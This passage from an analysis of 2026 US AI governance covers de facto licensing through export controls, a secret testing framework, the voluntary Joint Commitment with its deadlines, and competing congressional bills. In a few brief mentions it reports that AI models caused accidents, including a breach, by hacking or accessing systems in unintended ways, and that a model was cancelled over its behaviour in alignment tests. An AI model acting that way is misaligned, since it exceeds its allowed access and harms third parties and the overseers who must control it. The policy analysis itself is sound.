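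Trump addressed that worry in section 3(c), which rules out using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Within days, OpenAI promised to comply, and Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Critics at Just Security thought testing for hacking ability was worthwhile but said the order's main flaw was that the testing is voluntary, because a voluntary system can't bind a developer that doesn't want to take part.

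The framework was also poorly suited to the accidents that followed. It is meant to find out what a hostile person could do with a model that is nearly ready for others to use, so OpenAI could have taken part in every step and still had the breach.

### Do companies need approval in practice?

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration used Commerce Department export controls to remove a competitor's product from the market. The controls covered both Mythos and its public version, Fable, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though Third Way's account mentions only Fable. Officials feared that foreign adversaries would use the technology against American companies and infrastructure. Americans lost access too, presumably because a company can't easily withhold a public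 product only from foreigners.

Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. Altman announced the "bad news" that, at the government's request, the model would go only to a small group of partners, whose names OpenAI had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general launch, ending a restriction that had lasted twelve days.

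In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government was choosing which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't provide approvals for private companies' releases.

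The official was right about the law, since neither the June order nor any federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. But the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's actions together amount to licensing, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Hyperdimensional, which doubts that government standards can keep up with AI, predicted the same outcome when Trump signed the order. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that a bill requiring approval before release would put the administration's current approach into law.

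Many observers with very different starting points agree on this description, so it is probably accurate for the models the government worries about. In practice, a large American developer whose model is very good at hacking needs the government's consent. Export-control law gives the executive branch wide discretion, and after a refusal a developer could lose most of the few months in which a new model earns back its costs.

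The evidence is still limited to two cases in one month, both about cybersecurity. No company has openly refused, so nobody knows what would happen if one did. There is no sign that officials have held back a model because it might deceive its users or help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI itself decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of the model's behaviour in alignment tests.

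### Secret rules

The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August, roughly on schedule. It invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to review a draft, but *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the text to be published, and that the preview had largely left out developers of open-source models.

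The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covers, who has read it, and whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces don't independently confirm each other.

Conner's strongest point is about favouritism. The Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic since February and has tried to designate it a "supply chain risk". Conner accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and another president might have imposed them. But when the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was made for security or as punishment. He imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a trusted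 partner and refuses the Democrats. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the public couldn't find out if it had.

This policy's secrecy and thin basis in statute resemble those of nuclear power policy in the 1950s, and they may make it just as vulnerable once critics gain influence over decisions.

### "Morally binding"

The accidents led to a new agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The White House released it on 29 September, after Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had lunch there that day with the heads of the largest technology companies. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

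Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four points at length. Each company will:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
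3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

The wording on unintended hacking is clearly a response to the summer's accidents. The agreement also covers training, which the 2023 White House pledge and the June order did not. In other ways it is weaker than earlier promises. In Seoul, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold, but none of the agreement's four points would require a company to stop. The points also don't require a company to publish the auditor's findings.

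The agreement carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution, in a way". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he also planned a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise".

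Zuckerberg seems to have played a large part in the agreement. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he proposed it at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then wrote the draft. If the reports are right, the head of a regulated company drafted the government's main public response to the accidents. Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts this kind of concession when the threat of legislation grows. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

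Among the signatories, Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", and Zuckerberg called the agreement a start. Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. Supporters see this gradual approach as a strength. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves important questions open.

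### A requirement with no stated penalty

Trump's overseers were soon named the Super Intelligence Force. His administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a Pentagon under-secretary; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission.

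On 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the task force issued a statement saying it expected every AI company to disclose incidents involving its models immediately and to repair any harm. Its leaders wrote that this process was "not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the statement as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

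The legal force of this requirement is doubtful. Federal officials normally need statutory authority to impose a duty on private companies, and the full statement, which Curi and colleagues reproduce, cites no statute, regulation or executive order. The closest thing to a legal basis in it is a "memorandum of understanding" with the frontier developers, apparently the Joint Commitment. But that agreement is voluntary, none of its four points concerns reporting to the government, and most AI companies never signed it. Trump told prosecutors in June to prioritize cases of AI-assisted hacking, but a law against hacking doesn't require anyone to report an accident.

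The statement also doesn't define an incident, set a deadline other than "immediately" or specify a penalty. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, repeats that officials specified no enforcement mechanism, but it relies on the Axios story and isn't independent confirmation.

The October requirement is therefore best understood as a demand from powerful officials. Companies will probably obey it much of the time, because the same administration awards federal contracts and took two models off the market in June. But a company that kept an incident secret would not clearly have broken federal law. California's law does carry a fine, but its definition of a critical incident was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face breach.

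The demand also looks less impressive because Anthropic found the incidents in late September and reported them before any federal official had claimed that reporting was compulsory. It will be properly tested only when a company has an incident it would rather hide.

### Dates for the promises

The Joint Commitment originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the task force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House published a list of dates that evening. The table matches these dates with the four points, using the White House statement as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

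| Point in the Joint Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Controls on models | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to hold a review meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Unlike most earlier promises, the promise to hire an auditor by December 31 can be checked. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the commitments remain voluntary. The companies also write the "minimum internal standards" themselves, so the audits, like those in Illinois, could show that a company follows its own rules without showing that the rules are good.

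OpenAI and Anthropic should have little to do to meet the deadlines, because they already had outside evaluators at work. Nvidia, Meta and SpaceX may have to do more. The value of the exercise will depend on what the task force does if one of the six companies misses a deadline.

### One senator's objection

On the day of the White House lunch, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a stronger proposal by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report safety or security incidents, or 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

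Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. But he said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

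Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. Republicans were divided over the voluntary approach. Josh Hawley of Missouri called that same day for mandatory testing before deployment, while Thom Tillis of North Carolina was considering some form of certification based on rules that companies set for themselves.

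Outside the White House, Speaker Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and praised the industry's statement of principles, but he did not commit to any bill. According to Duball, he also said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of a House task force on AI. This is an awkward argument for delay, because the next set of recommendations would also become obsolete if Congress waited.

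On 16 September, thirteen days before the Joint Commitment, 20 organisations asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published their letter (ARI, 2026), and the signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signatories described voluntary transparency as progress, but said it went only as far as companies allowed. The Joint Commitment provided for independent audits on a voluntary basis, but did not include binding government standards or freedom for states to go further.

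### Three bills

By early December three better-developed bills had appeared. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, began as a bipartisan proposal. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, so most of the drafting must have come before the disclosure. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill that would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, with the aim of avoiding a patchwork of state rules. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and an original co-sponsor, has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

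| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
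| Power over releases | Government may block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary may block an unacceptably dangerous model |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, the strongest of the three. It would set binding safety standards and require testing for models used inside a company as well as those released publicly, so it would cover models like the ones that caused the Hugging Face breach. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could limit how fast a company's models improve or require continued human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI development.

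The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so it wouldn't meet the coalition's first demand. MONITOR would require a licence for each advanced model. The administration already has similar control over models with strong hacking abilities, so the change would be smaller than it sounds, but developers would at least know the rules.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin only 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in June 2027, most measures would start in December 2028, a month after the next presidential election. The delay would give a new regulator time to hire staff, but several generations of models would come out in the meantime, and the rules might be outdated by the time they took effect.

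None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In 2025 Republicans had tried to pass a ten-year ban on such laws, and even the bipartisan FRONTIER Act of July 2026 aimed for uniform rules. Disagreement over whether federal law should override state law had also delayed oil-spill liability bills for years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Democrats seem to have decided that the states' laws are worth keeping, but Cruz and the White House have not agreed.

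### A new Congress and the same president

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, after their large victories in November. Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Supporters of a law will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and bring a bill to the floor.

Legislation will still face a great deal of friction. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Trump has continued to oppose legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes. Democrats would almost certainly need Republican help for that, and so far only one Republican backs any of the three bills.

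The veto also gives Trump bargaining power. He has signed a text that allows for future laws, so he might accept a statute based on the Joint Commitment in exchange for preemption of state laws. That federal law could impose lighter duties on developers than California and Illinois do. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that the president can't easily reject, such as the annual defence bill, as Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025.

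### Who would do the testing?

A federal law would also need a tester that both companies and the public trust. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which the SAFE AI bill calls CAISI. The administration now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report on 8 November that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the department. The request may be innocent, because the White House can't coordinate a response to a dangerous model without knowing the test results. But the administration was in a legal fight with one of the companies whose models the centre may test. Informal reporting leaves few records, so it would be hard to establish later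 whether political staff had influenced a finding.

This weakens the case for simply turning today's practice into law. The inspectors that American nuclear operators created after Three Mile Island were backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant through a known legal procedure. All three bills would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. Under such a law, a president could be lenient with a friendly company or harsh with a hostile one. Conner proposes that any power to restrict a model be temporary and come with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision.

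### Concession, early burst or completed burst

The disaster cases suggested four conditions for large change after an accident, and the summer of 2026 met them unevenly. The harm was easy to report but hard to picture, since a break-in on a company's servers produces no image like that of an oil-soaked bird. The image of companies as having the risks under control was already weak, both in the polls and among the companies' own executives. Organised groups had demands by mid-September, but the most detailed bills came months after the first disclosure. The venue was the biggest obstacle. The executive branch could act but preferred a voluntary agreement, and Congress could not overcome opposition from Cruz and Johnson. Given these conditions, one would expect tighter supervision and no quick statute, which is what happened.

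The Joint Commitment and its deadlines are a good example of negative feedback. Public pressure rose and the companies made a concession, but they still wrote and interpreted their own safety rules afterwards. The government did impose a binding rule after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, but that accident killed eleven people, and regulators had wanted the rule for years. An AI accident that killed people would be a much harder test of whether another pact is enough.

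The June interventions can't be negative feedback, because they moved a decision from the companies to the government. Within about three months of the Mythos announcement, the government went from receiving voluntary test results to deciding who could use a finished model, which was a large change for the models concerned. If this was a punctuation, a new capability caused it, not an accident. That fits the theory, which has never required a disaster, but it fits poorly with the common expectation that self-governance will last until something goes badly wrong.

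The punctuation was narrow, though, and could easily be undone. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and he or a successor could drop the current practice without revoking an order, because it isn't written in one. Older data on American policy give some reason to expect this pattern, since executive orders have shown less extreme changes than statutes on one common measure.

Congress shows the signs of an early punctuation. New participants have joined the debate, legislators have moved from general statements to detailed bills, and the main proposals no longer try to shut out the states. But the same signs would appear before an ordinary failure, in which attention fades and the bills never leave committee. Warner's bill, the only one senators had tried to pass by early December, did not reach a vote.
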